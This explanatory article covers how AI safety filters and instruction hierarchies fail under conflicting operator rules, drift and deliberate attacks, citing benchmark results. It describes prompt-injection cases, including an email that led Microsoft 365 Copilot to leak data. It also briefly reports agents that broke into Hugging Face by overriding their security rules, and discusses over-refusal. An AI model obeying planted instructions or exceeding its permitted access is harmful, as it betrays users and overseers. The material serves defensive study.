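# How AI safety filters fail under contradictory instructions, drift and attack

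## The filters around a language model and the ways they can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents on these models, and they nearly always want to limit what the product will do. A safety filter is any part of the system meant to stop harmful or forbidden behaviour.

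The company that builds the product, called the operator, can write rules in ordinary language in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. The company that made the model can train it to decline certain requests, and these are called trained refusals. Either company can also add a classifier, a separate program that labels text going into or coming out of the model as acceptable or not. A classifier that is itself a language model is usually called a guard model.

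All of these filters are statistical. A language model or classifier returns whatever answer its training made most likely, rather than the definite yes or no of a password check, and on some inputs that answer is wrong.

### One request through a billing assistant

Suppose a phone company runs an assistant that is allowed to discuss only billing. A customer writes that she paid twice in March and wants her money back.

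The model receives the system prompt before her message. The phone company wrote this prompt, which contains the assistant's role, the billing-only rule and perhaps a limit on refunds. Other parties have written instructions too. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on such instructions, describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider sets baseline rules that nobody further down can override, the operator adds rules within those limits, and the user's preferences rank lowest. The people who write one layer often cannot see the others in full, so the phone company may write a rule without knowing that it conflicts with one above it. The system prompt is only text and cannot block anything by itself, so its effect depends on what the model later does with it.

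Next, an input classifier checks the customer's message. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft runs each prompt through several classification models, which grade it as safe, low, medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the grade reaches the level the operator chose, the operator's software gets an error instead of an answer. Operators can set that level separately for prompts and responses, but for OpenAI's models there, they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off.

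A filter that checks only for harmful content would let a billing assistant receive a request for a pancake recipe as well as a complaint about a double charge. Keeping the assistant to billing takes a different kind of check. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one in which a language model judges whether a query falls within the assistant's permitted function before the query reaches the assistant. A second check then applies the same limit to the response.

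An input check that reads only the latest message will miss anything that arrives another way. Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic controls these classifiers, and the user controls only part of what happens after a block. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers most blocked requests by default. If the user turns that off, the conversation pauses instead.

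The model then processes the system prompt, the message and the earlier conversation together, and either answers or refuses. A refusal is generated text, just as an answer is, so no separate switch controls it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the "chain of command" that the company wants its models to follow, which ranks instructions by their source. Operators and users can change defaults such as tone, but not hard rules such as the one against helping to make a bomb. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of this target, one being that no training process covers every situation that arises in use. A model can err by answering when it should refuse or by refusing when it should answer. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did better on both counts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

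Once the model starts to reply, another classifier can check the text. An output classifier checks only the reply, while an exchange classifier checks it together with the prompt, which helps when the meaning of a reply such as "Yes, that will work" depends on the question. Microsoft's filter can usually withhold the whole reply if the operator waits for it to finish, but if the operator streams the reply, the customer sees the text generated before the filter detects a problem. The service also lets a request through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. It records this in an error message in the returned data, which the operator must check to know that the filter did not run.

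To give the customer a refund, the assistant has to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as the payments system. A content filter is little use here, because an instruction to refund £40 contains no hateful or violent language. The relevant questions are whether the customer asked for the refund and whether the company permits it. Microsoft offers two further checkpoints for assistants that use tools, both still in preview. One scans what the assistant proposes to send to the tool, and the other scans what comes back. Operators have to configure them. Controls on an assistant completely replace those on the underlying model, so a company that puts strict filtering on the model and light filtering on the assistant gets only the light filtering. Other combinations of checks are available in toolkits such as LlamaFirewall, one of several that *guardscope* (2026) surveys, which has a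 jailbreak detector, a scanner for insecure code and a check of the assistant's behaviour against its stated goal.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in unusual detail a classifier that checks a coding assistant's actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the assistant proposes. It does not read the assistant's prose, because a persuasive justification could influence its decision, or tool results, which may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results and attaches a warning to suspicious ones before the assistant reads them. After a block, the assistant can look for a safer approach, but the system brings in a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, and users can edit what it trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes.

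The obvious alternative is to have a person approve every action. In a study that Anthropic commissioned and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably makes the classifier look better by comparison, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

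### Contradiction, drift and attack

Each of these filters can fail while working exactly as its builders designed it. Three kinds of stress bring this about.

Instructions are contradictory when a model cannot follow all of them. For example, a phone company tells its assistant to discuss only billing, and a customer asks which handset has the best camera. The customer means no harm and may not know the rule exists. Under the instruction hierarchy, instructions from higher-priority sources win, so the assistant should follow the company's rule and decline. Researchers measure how reliably a model does this with a compliance rate, the share of conflict tests in which it follows the higher-priority instruction. An operator can also contradict itself, for instance by telling the assistant both to stick to billing and to answer every question in full.

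Drift means that the filter stays the same while something around it changes. In distribution shift, the inputs change. Microsoft trained and tested its text filter for the four harm categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a customer who writes to the billing assistant in Finnish is using a language in which Microsoft did not test the filter. In instruction drift, the assistant follows its instructions less closely as the conversation gets longer. After forty messages, it may start giving holiday tips despite its billing-only rule. Representation drift affects classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers in which it encodes text, instead of the words. An update to the model can alter those vectors and mislead a classifier that learned from the old ones.

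In a deliberate attack, someone tries to make the filter fail. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do what its developer forbade. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model wrongly obeys. Either can be harmless. A customer might keep rewording her request until the billing assistant writes a limerick, because she bet a friend that she could get one. Or someone might hide a line in an uploaded invoice that instructs the assistant to end every message in rhyme.

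Unlike the Finnish speaker, the limerick hunter learns from each refusal and adjusts her next attempt, so her inputs move towards whatever the filter misses. The filter's error rate on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how it performs under attack.

### How a score becomes a decision

Most classifiers compute a score before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) obtained this score from guard models by stopping just before the model writes its label. They read off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word, scaled the two to add up to one, and used the result for "Unsafe" as the score. The filter flags anything that scores at or above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

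This can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful item that the filter passes, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. The usual measures are simple fractions:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The miss rate is the remainder.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

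Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, sometimes sharply. Chegini and colleagues trained a guard model to reason in writing before giving its verdict. At the default threshold, its recall averaged 76.9% over nine test sets, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When they moved the threshold to hold false positives to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. Without the written reasoning, recall at the same 1% limit was 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed nearly all the scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts had about the same confidence as right ones and no threshold could separate them.

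The two stages of Anthropic's check on coding actions show the same trade-off. A quick first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions. With both stages in place, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% but the miss rate rose to 17%, which is about nine misses because the dangerous set held only 52 real actions.

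Recall also depends on which harmful requests are counted. A miss does little damage if the model would have refused the request anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then measured recall separately on the requests a target model refused and the ones it answered. On indirectly worded requests, the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the target refused and only 4% of those it answered.

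Operators cannot always control a filter's strictness by setting a score threshold. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 filters, mostly guard models such as Llama Guard, along with a few online services such as Microsoft's and Amazon's. They report that many of the online services return a verdict without a score. They also found no clear evidence that guard models' scores work as true probabilities, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of harm. When a general-purpose model outputs only BLOCK or ALLOW, operators can adjust only its written instructions, which is the problem that *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses.

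Operators can even misread which direction makes a filter stricter. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the score measures safety, so raising the threshold produces more alarms. Microsoft's "Low" setting is the strictest available because it blocks everything from low severity upwards, yet Microsoft's guardrails overview labels it "Least restrictive". An operator who trusts that label and wants the loosest filter will choose the strictest one.

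Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" that Anthropic deliberately builds into its cybersecurity classifiers, which block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Retraining a classifier, unlike moving its threshold, can in principle reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. The post gives no miss rate for either version, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that reduction came from letting more harmful requests through.

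### When harm is rare

A filter can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 999,900, or about 500. Of the roughly 595 flagged exchanges, 95 are harmful, a precision of about 16%.

In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

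precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, false positives make up most of the denominator unless f is even smaller. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict a model's misconduct before it happens, guards against it by calculating precision at an assumed 8% share of harmful cases. Precision depends heavily on this share. At 8%, the same hypothetical filter described above would have a precision of more than 99%.

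Moving the threshold in the same hypothetical service might give results like these:

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 500 | 16% |
| Low (strict) | 99 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

Going from the middle row to the strict one catches four more harmful exchanges and flags 4,500 more harmless ones. If a flag only sends the exchange to a human reviewer, the extra flags take up staff time. If it blocks the reply, 4,500 more people go without an answer. That is far too many if the filter is only keeping a billing assistant from discussing handsets, but it may be justified if the filter is keeping a model from helping with a biological weapon.

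### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden result. Some studies divide by the number of attempts and others by the number of targets, and the two rates can differ greatly.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, making 720 attempts per model. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83%, or 42 attempts, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review switched on. For an attacker who can try ten times, the more relevant measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. That share could be anywhere from 7% to 58%, because the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

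## When users or documents contradict the system prompt

No part of the software enforces the phone company's billing-only rule. In an ordinary program, the rule would be code and the customer's message would be data, so the program would stop if the topic was not billing, whatever the customer typed. With a language model, the surrounding software joins the system prompt, the customer's message and any documents into one long text, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it came from. The model processes the rule and the request that contradicts it in the same calculation, and it follows the rule only if training has made that likely.

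Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write down what a model should ideally do. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the sources of instructions from the highest priority to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that source i allows, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply satisfies both

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The phone company's rule limits the model to replies about billing. The model can also follow a customer's request for a short answer, but it should disregard a request for a camera recommendation, because no reply could satisfy both that request and the rule. OpenAI ranks four sources of instructions this way, from highest priority to lowest: its own system message, the operator's "developer message", the user, and the results that tools return. Other studies usually treat the first two as a single system prompt.

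No component of a language model carries out these steps, and even working out which text counts as an instruction takes judgement. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, imagine an assistant whose system prompt forbids it to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. The email is information to report if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes a request for the forbidden details if the user tells the assistant to answer new emails, so nobody could label it in advance as an instruction or as data.

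### Position, role and label

A system prompt differs from a user's message in that it comes first, carries the system marker and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026) tested which of these differences matters, using 1,080 small tasks with contradictory instructions, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field name. They kept the wording fixed and moved the instructions between the system prompt, user messages, tool results and saved notes. They used code to score about 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. Most of the models ran both with and without written reasoning before the answer, which made 26 configurations.

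When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first took precedence 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

Models often broke the operator's rule in the system prompt when a later line contradicted it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the rule 6% to 17% of the time, the newer Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI explicitly trained gpt-oss to prioritize instructions by their source, which probably explains much of the difference, although the model families differ in other respects too. These percentages exclude replies that followed none of the instructions. When all usable replies are counted, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator's rule only 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

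In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's rule was less effective in the real system prompt than when the same words, labelled as operator policy, were at the start of a user message. The gap appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. It may be due to the rule's position rather than the system marker, because these models' software also puts tool descriptions into the system message, so moving the rule to a user message placed it after them. The gap disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools.

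AI agents wrote the instructions for this study, and most are one line long, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a real product with a long system prompt. It should still worry operators that at most 2.9% of the replies in two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, based on a search for typical phrases. If the billing assistant drops the company's rule, its reply will rarely show it.

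A conflict does leave traces inside the model, though. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models system prompts that conflicted with user instructions. Some models more often followed the system prompt, some more often followed the user, and for others the system role made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user, but a simple calculation on its internal vectors could predict which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those vectors raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. That experiment covered one model and four conflicts, all about style, wording or format, so it is only weak evidence that developers could strengthen the system prompt's priority by changing a model's internal vectors.

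### Training a model to rank its instructions

The usual approach is to train the model to rank its sources of instructions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, then trained a model on invented conflicts in which the correct answer followed the higher-ranking source. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds absent from its training examples.

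*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reviews later approaches. Wu and colleagues labeled every piece of text in the model's input with its source, whereas earlier models had only a marker at the start of each message. Zheng and colleagues treated the problem as a reasoning task. They rewarded a model for working through the conflict and producing a reply that passed automatic checks.

Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, explain why such training often goes wrong. A model may break a rule because the task was too hard, in which case it learns nothing about which instructions take priority. If another model grades the answers, the model can learn to fool the grader. It can also learn to refuse anything that looks risky, which scores well when instructions conflict but makes the product useless.

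Their training set, IH-Challenge, is designed to prevent each of these problems. The tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checks every answer. Some tasks look forbidden but are allowed. In one, the system prompt contains a password and states that it is not confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure. During training, a second model writes the conflicting messages, tests them on the current version of the model being trained and makes them harder.

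Training GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But in ordinary conversations, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. The trained model's score on conflicts between OpenAI's own system message and the operator's developer message stayed at 86%.

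Including the tasks that only look forbidden produced a better model overall. When Guo and colleagues left them out, robustness rose a little further, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score in sensitive conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

They also paid 127 people to attack the models, offering a bounty for success and letting them keep revising their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the trained version. The success rates per attempt were only 1.5% and 0.4%, but attackers could try each task many times, averaging 52 attempts per task against the trained version.

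Smaller models handle conflicting instructions much worse, even when the conflict is harmless. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two of them to identify the language of a text. Without a conflict, Qwen3-4B scored 95.8 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 100. With a contradictory instruction in the input, their scores fell to 4.5 and 0.6.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the ranking itself exact. Their system splits the input into separate instructions, and a language model marks which pairs contradict each other. A logic solver, a program that finds the best solution under strict conditions, then picks the instructions to keep. Each instruction gets a weight

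w = B^(K − a)

where a is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools and documents, K is the number of levels, and B is a number large enough that one system instruction outweighs everything below it. The solver chooses the set with the greatest total weight that contains no contradictory pair. This keeps as much of the user's request as the system prompt allows.

On Qwen3-4B, adding the solver raised the score in one tool-use test from 1 to 77 when instructions conflicted. In single-turn tests of rule following, it raised the score only from 33.5 to 33.8. A language model still has to spot the contradiction before the ranking and write the reply after it, and either step can fail.

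A model can also be trained on the solver's choices so that it doesn't need the solver when it runs. The best version of this training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the language test from 4.5 to 70.7, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0.6 to 15.2. Learning to rank formatting rules evidently doesn't teach a model to rank all instructions, since Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt, falling from 25.6 to 20.3.

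One reason may be that training sets leave out some kinds of conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. The OpenAI and NVIDIA training sets they examined included constraints that clashed with goals or with other constraints, but no goals that clashed with each other.

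They built 9,544 examples of the missing kind from odd puzzles. In one, the system prompt instructs the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user tells the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct response is to wrap the user's message in the tags without obeying it. Training on these examples teaches a model to treat lower-ranking text as data to process, roughly as a conventional program does.

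To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues divided each model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one. Averaged over four existing benchmarks, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Google's Gemma 4 12B. Adding the puzzles to part of NVIDIA's training set also produced ratios 18.0 and 10.5 points higher than using that part alone. In a few categories the ratio exceeded 100%, so the model did better with a conflict than without one. This suggests that it had become too suspicious. Chen and colleagues did not test the models against attackers who adapt.

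### How often the ranking holds

The broadest measurements come from *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), a paper from the AI security company HiddenLayer. It tests 2,688 scenarios of two types. In the first, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the second, the user makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns content that contains an instruction. This is a prompt injection, and the benchmark treats it as a conflict between the user, who set the task, and a document with no authority to change it.

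McCauley and colleagues ran 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without, each five times, on 32 model configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate configurations. Some scenarios are simple exchanges, and others place the model in a simulated coding, shopping or health-support job where it chooses its own tools. A program checks each reply, with help from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, when the verdict depends on meaning. People also labelled 300 replies, and the automated pass or fail verdicts matched theirs every time.

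Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The mean was 84.6% when the system prompt conflicted with the user and 69.6% when the user conflicted with a tool result. Without a conflict, the models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the scenarios, so they could do the tasks themselves. Overall compliance varied little across the five runs, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points.

| Model | Date | System prompt against user | User against tool result | Overall |
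|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | March 2026 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | April 2026 | 95.6% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | March 2026 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 85.7% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | 77.7% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
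| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2025 | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |

A model that follows its system prompt when users contradict it may still obey instructions planted in documents. Grok 4.20, from xAI, kept to its system prompt about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet it obeyed planted instructions in well over a third of cases. On that half of the test it did no better than GPT-4o, which is about two years older. Closed models averaged 79.3% against instructions in tool results, compared with 55.5% for open-weight models. But the open-weight Gemma 4 31B had a higher overall score than 13 of the 19 closed configurations.

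Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 87.6% with no reasoning to 97.8% at the medium setting, and most of that gain came from resisting planted instructions. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore make the model less likely to follow the system prompt.

All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which the October 2026 studies by Laddha and Chen did not test either. The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injections included a somewhat newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested whole products with their extra checks switched on, so it cannot show how well a newer model ranks instructions by itself.

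The averages also hide large differences between the kinds of requirement that the models had to protect:

| Requirement | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| Which targets and details a tool call may use | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Format, wording and language | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
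| Keeping information private | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which actions the model may take | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Sticking to the user's task | not tested | 66.6% |

A rule that limits the assistant to one topic, like the phone company's, was among the easiest to keep, with 97.1% compliance. Models followed rules about tools less often. They obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on every tool but one 70.4% of the time, and a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. McCauley and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but developers train models heavily to use the tools they have, and a total ban conflicts with that training. A company that never wants its assistant to issue refunds would do better to remove the refund tool than to forbid its use.

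The models were better at resisting planted instructions to take drastic actions than to make small distortions. They resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to switch the language of the reply only 45.9% of the time and instructions to misreport a document's contents only 45.4% of the time. A user who relies on a misreported summary would have no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

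Compliance also depended on how the planted instruction was presented. It averaged 75.4% when the instruction simply followed the real content, but 64.0% when the instruction was formatted to appear outside the document and included a request to set aside the current task. Grok 4.20's compliance instead rose from 50.6% to 77.2%, perhaps because the more elaborate version was easier to recognise as an attack.

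A model could pass many of these tests by refusing to do anything, but most passes were useful answers. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 of the passes against tool results and found that the model had fully completed the user's task in 79.0% of them and substantially completed it in another 16.8%. The benchmark gives each category equal weight, and each scenario has only one user message, so an operator who cares mainly about refunds, or whose customers have long conversations, would need a different test.

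### When the document came by email

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security had found the flaw, which let an outsider send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could follow the instructions and leak internal information to the sender without the employee clicking on anything.

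Several safeguards had to fail for this to work. The classifier that should have recognised planted instructions missed them. The model then followed instructions in a stranger's email as if they came from its user. Finally, the controls on what a reply may link to or load failed to stop the data from getting out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and reported that no customers had been affected.

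The ranking can also fail when nobody plants instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they believed it might hold information that would help with their evaluation tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. Messages from other agents rank low, like any other outside text, but those agents acted as if they ranked at the top.

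Because a model can make this mistake with any text it reads, some designers keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. Most operators start by rewriting the system prompt, which is much easier.

### Does firmer wording help?

McCauley and colleagues tested three versions of the same rules on 99 scenarios in which a user directly asks the model to break one. The plain version only states the rule. A firmer version adds that the model must ignore attempts to override the rule and must not work around it, for example by encoding the forbidden content. The firmer wording raised average compliance with the rules from 78.3% to 93.2%. Compliance by Qwen 3 235B, the weakest model overall, rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

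The strictest version also prescribes a set refusal for the model to give, and average compliance was 85.0%. Replies to this version passed only if they followed the original rule and gave that refusal, so a billing assistant that politely declined to discuss cameras in its own words would fail. The figure therefore cannot show that the extra demand made models break the original rule more often.

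The strictest version counts a reply only if it both keeps the rule and gives a refusal, so its score is the minimum share of replies that kept the rule. If 85.0% of replies did both, the share that kept the rule could be anywhere from 85.0% to 100%, which may be lower or higher than the firmer version's 93.2%. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% on the firmer version to 41.1% on the strictest, but the score alone doesn't show whether it gave in to users more often or just worded its refusals differently.

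For planted instructions, average compliance was 63.4% with no warning, 69.3% with a short warning that tool results are untrustworthy, and 76.2% with a detailed warning about prompt injection. These figures are comparable because the scoring stayed the same here. The benefit varied widely between models, so an operator cannot tell in advance how much its own model will improve. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

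Another option is to state the priorities outright. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a numbered rank and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. Reasoning made many of the Qwen models much better at this. Among replies that followed any instruction, the largest Qwen model followed the right one 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. But even with only two ranks, no configuration reliably respected the ranking in 95% of all usable replies.

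Reminders also seem to help less as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the conflicting one made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the model on conflicting instructions, reminders and similar additions provided little further benefit, reduced capability by more, and sometimes made the model less robust. Tests with fixed requests also don't show how well a firmly worded prompt holds up against someone who keeps adapting their requests.

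Firmer wording is still worth trying, because it takes almost no effort and the average gains are large. The operator has to test it on the actual model and rule, and should count broken rules separately from refusals that use the wrong words.

### Missed, misranked or reasoned correctly and still broken

A compliance rate counts broken rules without showing what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh separate three causes, which the camera question to the billing assistant can illustrate:

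- The model misses an instruction. Its reasoning discusses cameras and never mentions the billing-only rule.
- The model ranks the instructions wrongly. It notices the rule but decides that the customer's wishes come first.
- The model reasons correctly and still answers wrongly. It concludes that it must decline, then recommends a handset.

To tell these apart, the researchers examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They tested 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a protected code. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the rule and the request that contradicted it. A program checked whether each reply broke the rule, and a language model then judged where the reasoning first went wrong.

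The main cause of failure depended on the model and the task. On rule following, Qwen3.6-35B mostly misranked the instructions when they were close together and mostly missed one when they were far apart. On safety, it mostly misranked them at any distance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, failed on safety conflicts, it had typically reached the right decision in its reasoning but then gave the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade revealing it. The user asked the model to restate its instructions in another form. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the reply.

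Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of how it reached its answer, so the three labels describe what the model wrote. They are still useful because each cause calls for a different remedy. Repeating a rule may help a model that missed it, but does little for one that already quoted the rule correctly in its reasoning.

A model that fails to follow a rule can often still detect the conflict when that is its only task, and the repairs rely on this ability. Gemma 4 31B detected 99.6% of rule-following conflicts, and GPT-5.3 detected 99.4%. In a separate small test, Gemma still detected the conflict almost perfectly when a longer conversation had reduced its compliance to zero.

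One fix uses a second copy of the model to check whether the latest message conflicts with the earlier rules while the first copy starts its reply. If the second copy finds a conflict, the system discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. This check raised the typical waiting time by 17% on requests without a conflict, and it cannot catch a bad answer that follows good reasoning.

The other repair has the model draft a reply, review it against the rules and rewrite it if necessary. Because the review examines the finished text, it can catch failures from all three causes. It cut rule-following failures by 81% to 99%, depending on the model, but made the wait 48% longer. Both repairs also worked against planted instructions in AgentDojo, a test for assistants that use tools, where they reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.69% to zero without worsening its performance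 on ordinary tasks.

Safety conflicts were harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved its own refusals even when those refusals quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect. It also wrongly flagged 20.8% of harmless safety examples when checking its output, while Gemma and GPT-5.3 flagged none.

The repairs were much less effective against an attacker that could revise its message up to eight times. On GPT-5.3, the best reduction in failures was 86% on fixed requests and 45% against this attacker. In most of the attacks that still succeeded against the input check, the check had detected the conflict and the model had received a warning, but the model broke the rule anyway.

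## When the operator's own instructions contradict each other

Ranking instructions by source cannot settle a conflict between two rules from the same source. Suppose the phone company's system prompt limits every reply to fifty words and also requires a full explanation of every charge. On a complicated bill, no reply can do both. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the set of replies the operator allows is then empty, so the model would disregard everything the operator wrote, including the billing-only rule. Yang and colleagues' logic solver would keep the billing-only rule, but it would have no basis for choosing which of the two contradictory rules to drop, because they carry the same weight.

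Such contradictions are easy to write by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says that different people often keep editing the same prompt, and reports that several early users found contradictions in their prompts when they checked.

### An urgent patient with no recorded consent

The guide's own example is an invented assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids it to book without the patient's explicit consent in her chart. Another tells it to give urgent patients the earliest same-day slot without contacting them first. Taken alone, these two rules require the following:

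| | Consent recorded | No consent recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case | May book | Must not book |
| Urgent case | Must book at once | Must book at once and must not book |

The rules conflict in just one of the four cases, so an operator who tests the assistant only on routine patients will never see the problem.

Suppose a patient writes at nine in the morning that a cut on her hand has swollen and she has a fever. The assistant classes her as urgent and finds one free slot, at eleven, but no consent in her chart. It could respond in several ways:

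- It follows the consent rule and leaves the slot open, and another patient may take it.
- It follows the urgency rule and books the slot, although she may be unable to come or unwilling to pay.
- It mixes the two by holding the slot provisionally and asking her to confirm. This breaks the ban on contacting her first, but it serves the purpose of both rules.
- It refuses to deal with the request, which respects the consent rule but leaves her without an appointment.
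- It asks whether she wants the slot before doing anything. This works if she answers quickly.

OpenAI's full prompt does include the mixed option, but only for patients whose consent status is "unknown". It has no instruction for urgent patients whose charts show that they have not consented. According to the guide, contradictions like this can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses up reasoning trying to reconcile them instead of picking one at random. OpenAI gives no measurements to support this.

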